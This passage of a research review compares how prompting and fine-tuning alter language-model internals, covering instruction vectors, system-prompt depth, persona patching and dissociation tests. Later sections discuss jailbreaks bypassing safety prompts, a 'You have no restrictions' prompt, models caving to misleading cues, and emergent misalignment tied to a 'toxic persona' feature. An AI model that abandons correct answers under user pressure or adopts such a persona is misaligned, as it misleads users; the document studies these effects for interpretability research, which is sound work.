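Instructions are easier to vary than examples, because a researcher can change the question while keeping the text it refers to the same. In *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior*, Cheng and Kriegeskorte (2026) used this to study what kind of change an instruction makes to the state at the last input token. In one of their six datasets, models read 1,920 short stories, once with the question "What topic is this text about?" and once with "What emotion does this text express?" At each layer, they looked for one map to turn the state under one question into the state under the other for every story. They fitted five kinds of map, each more flexible than the one before.

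| Map | Formula | What it can do to the states |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | $x + b$ | Shift them all by the same vector |
| Rotation with uniform scaling | $b + c(x - a)Q$ | Also rotate, reflect or evenly resize the whole pattern |
| Rotation with separate scaling | $b + (x - a)QD$ | Also stretch each axis by a different amount |
| Affine | $b + (x - a)M$ | Also mix the dimensions in any linear way |
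| Nonlinear | $b + g(x - a)$ | Also bend the pattern, using a small neural network $g$ |

They scored each map on stories left out of the fitting. If $D_0$ is the total squared distance between the states under the two prompts and $D_k$ is the distance that remains after applying map $k$, then

$$R^2_k = \frac{D_0 - D_k}{D_0}$$

and the contribution of a map is the amount by which it raises this figure above that of the previous map.

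The difference between the states produced by the two prompts grew almost steadily with depth in all six models, three of which also process images. Its squared size rose from 0.01–1% of the state's squared size in the early layers to 10–100% near the output. Translation explained the largest share of the difference, especially in the early layers. The more flexible maps explained smaller additional amounts, mostly from the middle layers onward. Translation explained less in the early layers of OPT-2.7B, an older model without instruction training, than in those of Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B.

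Differences accumulate with depth, as in Billa's measurements of fine-tuned models, so this profile does not show that the late layers are mainly responsible for following an instruction.

To test whether the maps matter for behaviour, Cheng and Kriegeskorte ran each model under prompt A, replaced the last token's state in one layer with its mapped version and let the model continue. They used keywords to check whether the output addressed prompt B's question and answered it correctly. Translation already steered the models substantially towards the new question. Every more flexible map improved the answers further, and the widest gap was between translation and the rest. Translation leaves out only the smaller part of the change, but that part made a clear difference to the answers, so share of variance is a poor guide to importance for behaviour.

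Cheng and Kriegeskorte conclude that an affine map is a good description of what a prompt does to these states, but the network may not be applying such a map. An affine map for Llama-3-8B has about 17 million free parameters, fitted to reproduce states in which the model may already have computed the emotion. The map could therefore extract a story's emotion from the topic-prompt state and convert it to the form that later layers use. Its success on new stories would then show that the emotion was linearly readable under either question. Translation is less open to this objection because it adds the same vector to every story's state and so cannot supply the answer for any of them.

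The design also limits how large the intervention's effect can be. Even when Cheng and Kriegeskorte inserted the real state from prompt B, later tokens could still attend to the words of prompt A in the context.

### Vectors for instructions

An instruction's effect arrives at the last token of the input. To find out whether the model summarises the instruction before processing the query, researchers have to patch an earlier position. In *Patches of Nonlinearity*, Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues (2026) patched the full stop or colon at the end of the instruction. Their prompts paired one query with different instructions, such as "Given an adjective, state its antonym" and "Given an adjective, state its comparative form". They recorded the state at the punctuation mark, then ran the query with a filler token in place of the instruction and inserted the recorded state there.

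Bigoulaeva and colleagues used OLMo-2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters, both in their base form and after supervised fine-tuning or preference training. They measured the reciprocal rank of the right answer, which is 1 if the model ranks it first, 0.5 if second, and so on. Patching improved the rank most at a few layers, so the models form a usable summary of the instruction before reading the query. The researchers call this summary an instruction vector.

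Patching two layers together often helped more than their separate effects would predict. For the question of whether an animal can fly, the best combinations in the 1B model included layers 3 and 7, although neither did much alone. The analysis overstates this effect in two ways. Moving an answer from second to first raises the reciprocal rank by 0.5, while moving it from tenth to fifth raises it by only 0.1, so two equal improvements can appear to reinforce each other. The significance test also covered only the ten best-scoring combinations for each task, which are the ones most likely to pass. However, the pattern also appeared in the logits, so the choice of measure probably does not explain all of it.

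If the query's tokens take information from the instruction at more than one depth, one would expect a combined effect. After a patch at layer 3 alone, the layers above it work from the inserted state but cannot attend to the rest of the instruction's words, so the keys and values at that position gradually diverge from the originals. A second patch at layer 7 corrects them from that layer onward.

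Bigoulaeva and colleagues then traced how information flows from the instruction to the answer in the 1B models, following each attention head to the token it attended to most. Different instructions activated nearly the same heads in the first four layers but different heads in later layers. The researchers conclude that instruction vectors act as "circuit selectors", and that the base model can form these vectors but needs instruction training before it can use them to select a circuit. If so, post-training changed how later layers respond to a representation that already existed. This evidence is observational because the tracing involved no intervention. A direct test would be to replace one instruction vector with another and check whether the later heads switch.

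Instructions and examples seem to affect the output through partly different mechanisms. Bigoulaeva and colleagues cite work by Davidson and colleagues (2025), who extracted vectors from both kinds of prompt and found that the vectors involve different but overlapping attention heads. The two kinds of vector also worked better together than separately. A location found for a task prompted with examples may therefore not apply when the same task is given as an instruction.

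### How deep do system prompts go?

Usama and Chang (2026), in *The System Prompt Illusion*, used one measure to compare many kinds of instruction. They ran 17 instruction-tuned models, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, on 100 general queries with and without each of 20 system prompts. For every layer, they computed CKA between the activations of the query's tokens in the two runs. They counted a layer as affected if the average CKA was below 0.95, and called the share of affected layers the prompt's penetration depth.

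| Type of system prompt | Example | Layers affected |
|---|---|---|
| Persona | "You are a Shakespearean actor" | 50.3% |
| Format | "Respond only in bullet points" | 44.5% |
| Domain | "You are a physics professor at MIT" | 26.2% |
| Safety | "Always prioritize user safety" | 7.3% |
| Minimal | "You are a helpful assistant" | 4.9% |

These are averages over the 14 models with up to 14 billion parameters. The order was the same in the larger models. In Llama-3.1-70B, persona prompts affected 81.5% of the layers and safety prompts 9.1%. Prompt length does not explain the difference, since the safety prompts were slightly longer than the persona prompts. Averaged over all the prompts, the share of affected layers ranged from 3.6% in Qwen2.5-1.5B to 68.8% in OLMo-2-7B.

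The threshold is a convention. Usama and Chang justify it by comparing two halves of the data under the same prompt, which gave an average CKA of 0.997 with a standard deviation of 0.003. They say the threshold is "approximately 300 standard deviations" below that average, but on these figures it is about 16. That gap is still much larger than the noise, and the ranking of the models hardly changed when they moved the threshold between 0.90 and 0.99.

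Usama and Chang conclude that models process safety prompts without deeply acting on them, and that this is why jailbreaks bypass the prompts so easily. Their measurements do not support this, partly because CKA cannot detect a uniform shift in activations. If a prompt adds the same vector $b$ to every token of the query, the activations change from $X$ to $X + \mathbf{1}b^\top$, where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones. CKA's centring step removes $b$, so the score between the two sets of activations is exactly 1 however large $b$ is.

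A safety instruction may well act in this way. Usama and Chang cite evidence that a single direction in activation space controls refusal. In Cheng and Kriegeskorte's experiments, the largest part of a prompt's effect was a shared shift, although they measured it across texts and not across the tokens of one text. Usama and Chang also trained a classifier on the difference between states with and without the system prompt. It identified the type of prompt with an average accuracy of 97.8%, and at least 85% at every layer. The types would be easy to tell apart if each added its own shift.

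The choice of queries is a simpler problem. They covered facts, reasoning, creative writing and following instructions. A prompt that tells a model to refuse illegal requests should change very little when nobody makes one, while a persona prompt is meant to change every answer. Measuring how deeply safety prompts act would require including harmful requests.

The permissive prompt "You have no restrictions" lowered CKA slightly in almost exactly the same layers as restrictive prompts did (a correlation of 0.997), and Usama and Chang infer that the two kinds of prompt engage the same pathways. This inference is open to a similar objection, because CKA measures only how much the pattern of activations changed. Two prompts that pushed the model in opposite directions could lower it by the same amounts in the same layers.

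Usama and Chang ran a narrow causal test on ten coding queries, such as writing a function that reverses a string. They replaced the activations in the five most affected layers with those from a run without the system prompt, and did the same for the five least affected layers. They measured the share of output lines that looked like code. In 16 of 17 models, patching the most affected layers changed this share more than patching the least affected ones. In the three largest models, the changes were above 0.42 for the most affected layers and below 0.03 for the least affected.

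That result shows that the layers with low CKA carry part of the effect of system prompts on the format of code. We would expect the same result with almost any measure of change, because replacing a state with a nearly identical one cannot have much effect. The researchers never patched safety behaviour, so they did not causally test the claim that safety instructions act only near the output. The study does establish that, on ordinary queries, persona and format prompts rearrange the activations in many more layers than safety prompts do.

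### Personas, tasks and re-reading the prompt

Many prompts combine a persona with a task, as in "As Warren Buffett, recommend a book". Xu (2026), in *As X, Do Y*, asked whether the two contributions simply add up. For each pair, Xu recorded the state $h$ under four prompts: one with the persona and the task ($XY$), one with the persona and a neutral task ($XB$), one with a neutral persona and the task ($BY$), and one with both neutral ($BB$). The separate effects are

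$$\Delta_X = h_{XB} - h_{BB}, \qquad \Delta_Y = h_{BY} - h_{BB}$$

If $\Delta_X$ and $\Delta_Y$ add up, then $h_{BB} + \Delta_X + \Delta_Y$ should be able to replace the real state $h_{XY}$. Xu made this replacement at one position in one layer and measured how far the model's probabilities for the next ten tokens moved, using KL divergence, which is 0 if the probabilities don't change.

In the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-2B, replacing the state at the last token of the prompt had almost no effect at layer 6, where the median divergence was 0.0004. The divergence rose to 0.033 at layer 10, 0.371 at layer 14 and 1.371 at layer 18. Replacing the state at the first two generated tokens had a smaller effect at layer 14, with a divergence of about 0.05. Two small Qwen models gave similar results in their early and middle layers, as did a larger set of 48 combinations with longer personas.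 Near the start of an answer, persona and task seem to combine almost by addition until somewhere past the middle of the network.

Divergence could also be low because the replaced state hardly matters. Most of the network comes after layer 6, and all the later layers can attend to the persona's words again. One of Xu's own tests suggests that this explains much of the low divergence. Xu had Gemma write 80 tokens for each of 24 combinations and counted the answers that contained a word typical of the persona, such as "redundancy" for an engineer.

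| Condition | Answers with a typical word |
|---|---|
| Full prompt, no intervention | 16 of 24 |
| Sum of the two effects inserted at layer 14 | 14 of 24 |
| Persona effect subtracted at layer 14 | 15 of 24 |
| Persona deleted from the prompt | 1 of 24 |

Inserting the sum of the persona's and the task's separate effects preserved the persona, but so did subtracting the persona's effect from the same state. This position made almost no difference to whether the persona appeared, so the test cannot support the claim that the two effects add. The direction of the change is better evidence at layer 14, where the combined effect had a cosine similarity of 0.87 with the sum.

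Xu also tried the reverse, inserting the state into a prompt that had "a thoughtful person" in place of the persona. Without a patch, the divergence from the full persona prompt was 3.05. Inserting the sum at layer 14 reduced it to 2.84, and inserting the real state from the persona prompt reduced it to 2.64, a recovery of only about 13%. Inserting the sum at several layers at once did no better, and with seven or nine layers the divergence was almost as high as with no patch.

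Function vectors can raise accuracy from almost nothing to 86%, while the real persona state has little effect. The length of the answer probably explains much of the difference. In the few-shot tasks, the model has to produce only one word, so the information needs to reach only the position just before it. A persona has to influence every word of an answer, and each new token can attend to the persona's text again.

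Xu infers this from the failed patches and did not intervene on the cache. Bannihatti Kumar, Arivazhagan and colleagues (2026) intervened on it in *Probing the Prompt KV Cache*, using mathematics and coding problems instead of personas. They let a model process the whole prompt and write a certain number of tokens, then replaced the prompt's keys and values from some layer up to the top and let the model finish. The replacement was either all zeros or the cache of a blank prompt, which had the same chat formatting but the letter "a" repeated in place of the problem.

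Qwen3-4B, which has 36 layers, solved 90% of the GSM8K problems in the sample. It still solved 88% with the blank cache in the top six layers from the first generated token, but only 48% with zeros in those layers instead. The top layers therefore need something to attend to at those positions, but not the content of the problem. The lower layers do need that content. When the replacement started low in the network and at the first token, the model could not solve the problems with either kind of cache. Three other models showed the same general pattern.

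The lower layers' dependence on the prompt decreased as the answer grew. When Bannihatti Kumar and colleagues replaced the cache in the top nine layers with the blank one, the model recovered to 87% if it had first written 25 tokens with the original cache. This may be because the first lines of a solution restate the numbers the model needs, so it can attend to its own text instead of the prompt. When they used zeros instead of the blank cache, recovery took about 170 tokens, but that figure means little because the median answer was 147 tokens long and most answers were already complete by then.

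Patching one position can therefore understate a prompted effect. Inserting the persona's state into a prompt without the persona does little, because the following tokens have no persona text to attend to. Removing its effect from a prompt that contains the persona also does little, because those tokens can still attend to the text. In Xu's experiment, the subtraction eliminated one answer out of 16, while deleting the words eliminated 15. The subtraction alone would suggest that the persona hardly mattered at layer 14, but it tested only one of many positions through which the persona acts. Measuring the whole effect would require replacing the prompt's keys and values in every layer, as Loos and Eberle did between two models, before narrowing the replacement to particular layers.

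## Testing whether trained and prompted effects depend on different layers

Most researchers have located trained and prompted effects in separate experiments. For example, Chaudhury patched layers to transfer the effect of preference training, while Usama and Chang patched layers to remove the effect of system prompts on code. If one study finds a peak at layer 8 and another at layer 20, the difference could come from the behaviour, the model or the score. To show that training and prompting depend on different layers, a researcher needs an intervention that disrupts one effect and leaves the other intact. Neuropsychologists call this result a dissociation and have argued for decades about what it proves.

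### Single and double dissociation

*Double Dissociation* (Davies, 2010) traces the term to the psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber, who in 1955 discussed patients with damage to the temporal lobes of the brain, which makes people worse at telling things apart by sight. If they can still tell things apart by touch, the result is a single dissociation. This could mean that only the visual task depends on the temporal lobes, or that both tasks do and the visual one is more fragile. Teuber therefore proposed looking for damage to another area that impairs the touch task and spares the visual one. Together, the two results form a double dissociation, and a difference in fragility cannot explain both.

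Two patients with memory problems show how informative this can be. HM could repeat back six digits but could not form new long-term memories. KF often failed to repeat back two digits but stored new material normally. Most psychologists at the time thought information had to pass through short-term memory to reach long-term memory, and KF's case was strong evidence against this.

*A theory of visibility measures in the dissociation paradigm* gives a short formal version of the argument. Suppose the scores on two tasks depend on a single process $p$, so that $C = f(p)$ and $D = g(p)$, and neither score falls when $p$ rises. If $C$ is lower in condition 1 than in condition 2, $p$ must be lower in condition 1, but if $D$ is higher in condition 1, $p$ must be higher there. Since $p$ cannot be both lower and higher, a double dissociation rules out a single process of this kind.

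For a language model, the argument replaces the two brain areas with two bands of layers, and the two tasks with the trained and prompted versions of one behaviour. In some ways it works better here than in medicine. Neuropsychologists have to assume that all healthy people share one mental architecture, whereas a network with frozen weights is the same in every run. They also have to assume that damage removes parts of that architecture without adding new ones. But patching inserts signals as well as removing them, and the hybrids in *Represented but misread* sometimes scored outside the range between the two original models. The proof no longer applies if inserting more of a signal can reduce the behaviour.

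### Objections to inferring separate systems

Ruling out a single process does not show that there are two separate systems. Chater (2003), in *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?*, gives the example of one person who is allergic to prawns but can eat peanuts, and another for whom the reverse is true. They form a perfect double dissociation, although people digest both foods with the same system, apart from a few chemical steps. In a language model, one attention head specific to the trained effect and another specific to the prompted effect could produce the same pattern, even if the two effects shared every other component.

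Damage can affect two tasks differently even if neither task has components of its own. Chater imagines a javelin thrower and a shot-putter who get blisters on different parts of the hand. Each could still manage the other's event, because both events use the whole hand but press on it in different places.

Back-up strategies can also create a double dissociation. Someone with an injured right hand can pick fruit with the left but cannot write on a blackboard, while someone with injured legs can write sitting down but cannot pick fruit. Healthy people use their hands and legs for both tasks, and the dissociation arises only because each injured person can work around the injury in one task but not the other. This objection matters most for prompts, because a token that does not attend to the instruction in one layer can still do so in another.

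Artificial networks can show double dissociations without having separate modules. In *Double Dissociation Without Modularity*, Plaut (1995) damaged a network that linked the spelling, meaning and sound of words. Damage to one pathway mostly impaired performance on abstract words and damage to another mostly impaired performance on concrete words, but random damage to either pathway could produce either pattern. In *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, Bullinaria (2005) reports that general damage to a network without modules can produce a dissociation between common irregular words and rare regular ones. He also warns that a single neuron can behave like a module in very small networks. One pair of interventions is therefore weak evidence of separate modules, and researchers should repeat each test with different training runs and different sets of components.

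Davies replies that these counterexamples refute a rule that few neuropsychologists ever followed. Like evidence in any other science, a double dissociation makes some explanations more likely than others and does not have to prove one. This seems right, and it means the value of a test depends on how many rival explanations its design excludes.

### A matched test

A fair comparison of the trained and prompted effects could go as follows:

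1. Choose one behaviour and one graded score for it, such as the log-probability of a fixed harmful answer minus that of a fixed safe answer.
2. Fine-tune the base model to show the behaviour, and write a prompt that produces it in the same base model.
3. Match the strength of the two effects. Scale the LoRA additions up or down, or change the wording of the prompt, until both raise the score by the same amount. Stay well below the maximum, and repeat the test at a second strength.
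4. Use the same questions in every run. Where there is no instruction, put neutral text of the same length, so that the question's tokens keep their positions.
5. Divide the network into bands of equal size before looking at any results.
6. Record what one band writes at the question and answer tokens, first in the fine-tuned model with neutral text and then in the base model with the instruction. Insert each recording into the base model with neutral text, and calculate the recovery fraction.
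7. Do the reverse. Record the band's writes in the base model with neutral text, insert them into the fine-tuned run and the prompted run, and measure how much of each effect disappears.
8. Repeat step 7 while blocking re-reading. In the layers above the band, replace the instruction's keys and values with those of the neutral text, so that these layers can use only what the lower layers have already picked up. Give the fine-tuned run the base model's keys and values at the same positions.
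9. Run the same tests with random components and with randomly rotated activation differences of the same size.

The test patches what layers write rather than whole states, because whole states also include what lower layers have added. In steps 6 and 7, both effects start from the base model with neutral text, so their recovery fractions are comparable.

*Represented but misread* shows why trained and prompted effects have to be tested at the same token positions. In its test with textbook summaries, inserting the fine-tuned model's states at the text's tokens moved the base model's score 22–46% of the way to the fine-tuned score at layers 2 to 12, and had no effect from layer 14 onward. Inserting states at the tokens after the text moved the score much further. If a researcher patched the text for one effect and the later tokens for the other, the choice of positions alone could make the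 two effects appear to depend on different layers.

### An invented example and two imitations

Suppose a 30-layer model gives bad medical advice equally often after fine-tuning and when prompted. A researcher tests band A (layers 6 to 12) and band B (layers 16 to 22). All numbers in this example are invented.

| Writes inserted into the base model | Trained effect recovered | Prompted effect recovered |
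|---|---|---|
| Band A | 80% | 15% |
| Band B | 15% | 80% |

This double dissociation suggests that training works mainly through band A and prompting mainly through band B. The evidence would be good if the removal tests supported the same conclusion. But if the score has a threshold and a ceiling, a much smaller difference could produce the same table.

In a hypothetical example, each effect is a total push of 10 towards bad advice. In the fine-tuned model, 5.5 of this comes from band A and 4.5 from band B. In the prompted model, 4.5 comes from band A and 5.5 from band B. The researcher measures the percentage of answers that contain bad advice, which is 15% for a push of 4.5 and rises by 6.5 percentage points for each additional 0.1, up to a maximum of 100%. A push of 5.5 therefore gives 80%, and the full push of 10 gives 100%. These results match the table above, even though both bands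 contribute almost equally to both effects. Measuring the push itself would give recovery fractions of 55% and 45%.

Unequal strength can mislead even when both effects use the layers in the same way. Suppose that band A supplies 55% of the push and band B 45% for both effects, but the prompt's total push is 12.5 instead of 10.

| Writes present | Bad advice, trained (push of 10) | Bad advice, prompted (push of 12.5) |
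|---|---|---|
| Both bands | 100% | 100% |
| Band A only | 80% | 100% |
| Band B only | 15% | 88% |

The two full effects look equal because both are at the ceiling. Removing band A leaves only band B, which cuts the trained behaviour to 15% but the prompted behaviour only to 88%. A single mechanism with one difference in strength produces all of these results. A researcher might still mistake them for a double dissociation and conclude that the trained effect needs band A while the prompted effect does not, and that band B is enough only for the prompted effect.

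Davies describes a check, due to the neuropsychologist Tim Shallice, that catches this mistake. Each band must favour a different effect, and the two effects must also rank the bands in opposite orders on the same test. The second table fails because band A recovers more than band B for both effects. The first table passes because band A recovers more for the trained effect and band B recovers more for the prompted one. The check does not detect the exaggerated 55–45 split, because the order does reverse there, so the researcher also needs a graded score.

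### Few-shot learning and fine-tuning on the same questions

The best-known comparison of prompting and fine-tuning is *The Representation Landscape of Few-Shot Learning and Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (Doimo, Serra and colleagues, 2024). It tested Llama and Mistral models on 9,181 multiple-choice questions from MMLU. The models were either given up to five worked examples in the prompt or fine-tuned with LoRA until they were about as accurate as with five examples. At each layer, a clustering algorithm grouped questions with similar activations at the last token.

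They then measured how well these groups matched the 57 subjects and the four answer letters, using an index that is 0 for no match and 1 for a perfect match. The table gives approximate peak values, except where it gives a limit or a range.

| Model | Subject, no examples | Subject, five examples | Answer, five examples | Answer, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | below 0.27 | 0.82 | below 0.05 | 0.25 |
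| Llama-3-70B | below 0.27 | 0.72 | 0.35–0.40 | 0.45 |
| Mistral-7B | below 0.18 | 0.63 | below 0.05 | 0.20 |

When the prompt contained examples, the first half of the network grouped questions by meaning, with related subjects such as physics and chemistry in neighbouring groups. Fine-tuning left the first half much as it was in the base model and sharpened the grouping by answer letter in the second half. In Llama-3-8B, the change came at around layer 17 of 32.

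This looks like a dissociation between early and late layers, but the evidence is representational, not causal. Doimo and colleagues did not remove the grouping by subject to see whether the examples stopped helping, and a model may group questions by subject without using the grouping to answer them. Some of the grouping may come from shared text, since the set that supplied the examples has only five per subject, so questions on the same subject probably came with the same examples.

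The answer groups in late layers may partly reflect confidence. Doimo and colleagues explain that a model can choose the right letter without forming clear groups, and that the groups become more distinct as its certainty increases. Prompted and fine-tuned models with similar accuracy can still differ in certainty. In *IA2*, Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2025) used the same four labelled sentences either as a prompt or as training data for Qwen3-4B. On the sentiment of financial news, accuracy was 64% with the prompt and 67% with training, but the error in the model's probabilities was 0.12 with the prompt and 0.31 with training. A difference in late layers could therefore reflect how strong the two effects are rather than which layers they depend on. The difference between prompted and fine-tuned models was also smaller in Llama-3-70B, where the prompted model formed answer groups almost as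 clear as those of the fine-tuned one.

The choice of measure changes which layers appear to differ. Mishra and colleagues used cosine similarity to compare the attention outputs of prompted and fine-tuned models at the answer tokens. The outputs were most similar near the first and last layers and least similar in the middle. Doimo and colleagues instead found differences in how states form groups in the early and late halves of the network. The two results are compatible, because states can point in similar directions and still form different groups. Testing which layers the behaviours depend on would still require an intervention.

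*Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate* (2026), a study of how models fail on altered inputs, found that the signal of a coming failure became clear only in late layers, whereas restoring clean activations helped most in early ones. In Llama-3-8B, the best layer to patch was layer 1. A difference may therefore become easy to see only many layers after its cause.

### Expert models made by prompting and by training

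In September 2026, Sourati, Wu and colleagues compared prompting and fine-tuning over a wider range of behaviours in *Cognitive Expert Language Models Better Align with the Corresponding Brain Systems*. They turned each of three base models into six "experts", in areas such as spatial, numerical and social thinking, once with system prompts and once with LoRA, then ran the experts on the same stories. Measured with CKA, fine-tuning moved the six experts' representations 1.4 to 6.8 times further apart than prompting did, and increasingly so in deeper layers.

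Sourati and colleagues did not match the strength of the two methods. They evaluated the fine-tuned experts on how well they predicted text in their area and the prompted experts on what they wrote, so the two sets of figures are not on the same scale. CKA cannot detect uniform shifts, so it may make the prompted experts look more similar than they are. As with Billa's measurements, the increase with depth could come from differences accumulating across layers.

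The study's own control is the best reason not to treat these distances as evidence of what each layer does. Adapters trained on text in styles such as pirate English, or with the vowels missing, gave the models no expertise, yet they moved the representations further apart than expert prompts did at every layer. Larger distances also did not make the experts better at the study's main task, which was to predict activity in the matching regions of the human brain. Prompting and fine-tuning did about equally well at this, and among the fine-tuned models, the sets of experts whose brain predictions differed most tended to match the regions worst.

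### Trained and role-played paranoia

Behaviour can also suggest that training and prompting work differently. In *Modeling Pathology-Like Behavioral Patterns in Language Models Through Behavioral Fine-Tuning*, Milano and Marocco (2026) used LoRA to train two instruction-tuned models on 1,000 everyday scenarios. The models had to pick the number of a suspicious response, such as assuming that a neighbour who looks at the house is spying. Afterwards, the Llama model gave threatening interpretations of ambiguous events an average probability of 89%, compared with 18% for a version trained on healthy responses.

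When Milano and Marocco instead told the original Qwen model to "act paranoid", it mixed paranoid statements with refusals and reminders that it was an AI. The fine-tuned model gave detailed persecutory answers without disclaimers. Milano and Marocco conclude that the trained paranoia is intrinsic and the prompted version is a performance.

The contrast is a good reason to run a test, but it isn't evidence about layers. Milano and Marocco acknowledge that they did not examine the models' activations, and they give examples of the role-play without counting how often the disclaimers appeared. The instruction to act may itself have led the model to comment on acting. A closer comparison would give the original model a few dozen of the training scenarios with their suspicious answers, without mentioning a role. If the disclaimers disappeared, the two versions would be similar enough for a matched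 test. Otherwise, any difference between layers might come from the disclaimers rather than the paranoia.

### The closest causal comparisons

No one appears to have published a matched double dissociation between trained and prompted versions of the same behaviour. The closest experiment is in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, which studies "caving", in which a model abandons a correct answer because the prompt contains a misleading cue such as "I think the answer is B".

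The researchers used two methods to make the base version of Llama-3.1-8B cave. They either fine-tuned it with LoRA on about 200 ordinary assistant examples that contained no cues, or left its weights unchanged and put eight ordinary dialogue turns before the question. The dialogue turns raised its caving rate from 0.22 to 0.69 on questions where an instruction-tuned model caves. The same texts did not produce caving when they were written as plain questions and answers without chat roles.

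In both cases, the researchers then reset a few attention heads to the outputs they had when the prompt contained no cue.

| Source of caving | Heads reset | Changed answers reversed | Random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on about 200 examples | 8 | 54–73% | at most 3% |
| Eight dialogue turns in the prompt | 6 | about half | at most 7% |

This is good evidence that the trained and prompted versions of caving both depend on a small group of heads. The test was not matched, since the heads, the questions and the strength of the two effects all differed. The intervention also blocks the effect of the cue itself, so it shows that both models use these heads to follow a cue, but not where training or the dialogue turns make the models responsive to cues.

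Other tests suggest that training acts outside these heads. Giving an instruction-tuned model the base model's query and output weights for these heads barely changed its caving, but copying a fine-tuned model's early layers into the base model made the base model cave more. In two other models, attention patterns in six middle layers, just below the heads that attend to the cued letter, accounted for 61–73% of the change in the cue's effect during the later reinforcement-learning stage. No one has run the same swap for the dialogue turns to see whether they act through the same middle layers.

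Zhu and colleagues also linked a prompted difference to a trained one through Qwen3's thinking subspace. But they did not test the prompted mode and the trained gain with the same interventions, so their results do not show whether any layer matters for only one of them.

Research on training system prompts into a model's weights has mainly shown that it can be done. *Transmuting prompts into weights* (2025) describes how to change the weights of Gemma 3 1B so that its activations without the line "Multiply the numbers:" imitate its activations with that line. Ten examples and ten training steps were enough for perfect accuracy on the training problems. This method is a useful positive control for the matched test, because a model trained to copy the prompted activations at every layer should show little or no dissociation.

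### What each result would imply

At least four kinds of organisation could connect the trained and prompted versions of a behaviour, and they predict different results.

| Organisation | Inserting one band's writes | Removing one band's writes |
|---|---|---|
| Separate mechanisms | Different bands recover the two effects | Each removal stops one effect and spares the other |
| Different entry points to a common late pathway | Early bands differ, and a late band recovers both | Removing the late band stops both effects |
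| One mechanism at different strengths | Both effects rank the bands in the same order | The weaker effect disappears first |
| Redundant routes | Several bands each recover much of an effect | No single removal does much |

Separate mechanisms would be the best explanation if the two effects crossed over at every strength tested, in both insertion and removal, and still did so when re-reading was blocked. The researcher would still have to find out how much of the network is separate. If removing one head from each band were enough to produce this crossover, the two effects could share almost everything else.

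Perhaps the most natural guess is that trained and prompted effects begin at different points in the network, since changed weights and instructions enter the computation in different ways. Both effects must eventually produce the same words, so some overlap near the output is guaranteed and tells us little. It is more informative to find out how early the two paths meet. One way is to replace what a band of layers adds to the residual stream in the fine-tuned run with what the same band adds in the prompted run. If the behaviour survives the replacement from layer 15 upwards but not below, the later layers can probably use either version. The results on caving fit this picture, with shared heads in the middle and late layers and a trained change that seems to begin lower down.

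If training and prompting drive one mechanism at different strengths, changing the strength should make the apparent differences disappear. To check this, a researcher can test several bands of layers at several strengths and plot the recovered trained effect against the recovered prompted effect. With a single mechanism, all the points should lie on one rising curve, which need not be straight. *Unconscious cognition without post hoc selection artifacts* describes this approach, which psychologists call state-trace analysis. Points clearly off the curve would be evidence for more than one mechanism, provided that the patches do not distort the score.

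Redundant routes behave like the OR circuits that Heimersheim and Nanda describe, so inserting any one band would produce the behaviour, but removing any one band would not stop it. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves, for a simplified model, that the two tests can disagree in this way. Removing bands in pairs would reveal the redundancy. Prompted effects may well be more redundant than trained ones, because later layers can re-read the prompt. If so, a prompted effect would survive removals that stop the trained effect, even if both normally used the same components.

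The answer may also depend on how the model learned the behaviour. Mishra and colleagues trained models so that, at every layer,

$$\text{attention}(x;\, W') \approx \text{attention}(s + x;\, W)$$

where $W$ and $W'$ are the attention weights before and after training, $x$ is the question and $s$ is the set of examples in the prompt. The trained model had to imitate the prompted model's activations, and not only its answers. With four examples of film-review sentiment, ordinary fine-tuning reached 65% accuracy and the prompt 85%. Training on the activations first and then on the answers reached 90%, and across their experiments it left the activations much closer to the prompted ones. The matched test could therefore find a dissociation in a model trained only on answers and none in a model trained to imitate the prompt, even if both behaved alike.

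## Representations that trained and prompted effects share

If training and prompting reach the same behaviour through a common late pathway, some representation should respond to both. That representation may well exist before fine-tuning starts. Prakash and colleagues found that arithmetic training improved entity tracking mostly through attention heads the base model already used for it. Other researchers have since looked for the same kind of reuse elsewhere, most closely in emergent misalignment.

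### Persona features in GPT-4o

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a few entries in a large dictionary of directions. In one common design, an activation $x$ becomes

$$z = \text{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b) + c), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b$$

where TopK keeps the $k$ largest entries and sets the rest to zero. Each entry of $z$ is a feature, and the matching column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is its direction in the residual stream. Researchers interpret a feature by reading the texts that activate it most.

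Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, trained an autoencoder with 2.1 million features on the middle layer of OpenAI's GPT-4o, using text from the model's pre-training data. They then compared GPT-4o with versions fine-tuned on insecure code or on bad advice about health, law, cars and other subjects:

1. Run the original and the fine-tuned model on 44 questions that tend to bring out misalignment, and record the features.
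2. Rank the features by how much their average activation rose after fine-tuning, and take the top 1,000.
3. Add each feature's direction to the original model at every token, and keep the ten features that cause the most misalignment while leaving at least 90% of answers coherent.
4. Subtract the same directions in the misaligned models and see whether they recover.

The fourth step is the better test, because the third step selects features for their ability to cause misalignment. Subtracting each of the ten features also reduced misalignment. The strongest was a "toxic persona" feature, which in ordinary text responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. The rise in its activation separated every misaligned model in the study from every aligned one. Its activation also rose when only 5% of the training data was bad, before the models gave any misaligned answers.

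Prompts activate these features too. The toxic persona feature responds strongly to jailbreaks (prompts meant to bypass safety training) that tell the model to play a character, and three sarcasm features respond to instructions to be a sarcastic assistant. A user's prompt and a fine-tune on bad car advice can therefore increase the activation of the same feature in the same layer, although this does not show where in the network either effect begins.

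Wang and colleagues also produced broad misalignment by reinforcement learning, in which the model receives only a score for each answer it writes. A score carries much less information than an example answer, so this result makes it less likely that the overlap comes from a fine-tuned model copying prompted behaviour from its training data. That could happen because researchers usually get the bad advice used for fine-tuning by prompting a model to write it.

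In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open-weight models. Steering an aligned model with a single feature made as many as 62% of its answers misaligned, and steering misaligned models the other way brought their rates of misaligned answers nearly back to the original levels. The effect of fine-tuning depended on the format of the training text as well as its content. Question-and-answer pairs caused misalignment, but human-written documents with the same content did not reliably do so.

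### Persona vectors and what they predict

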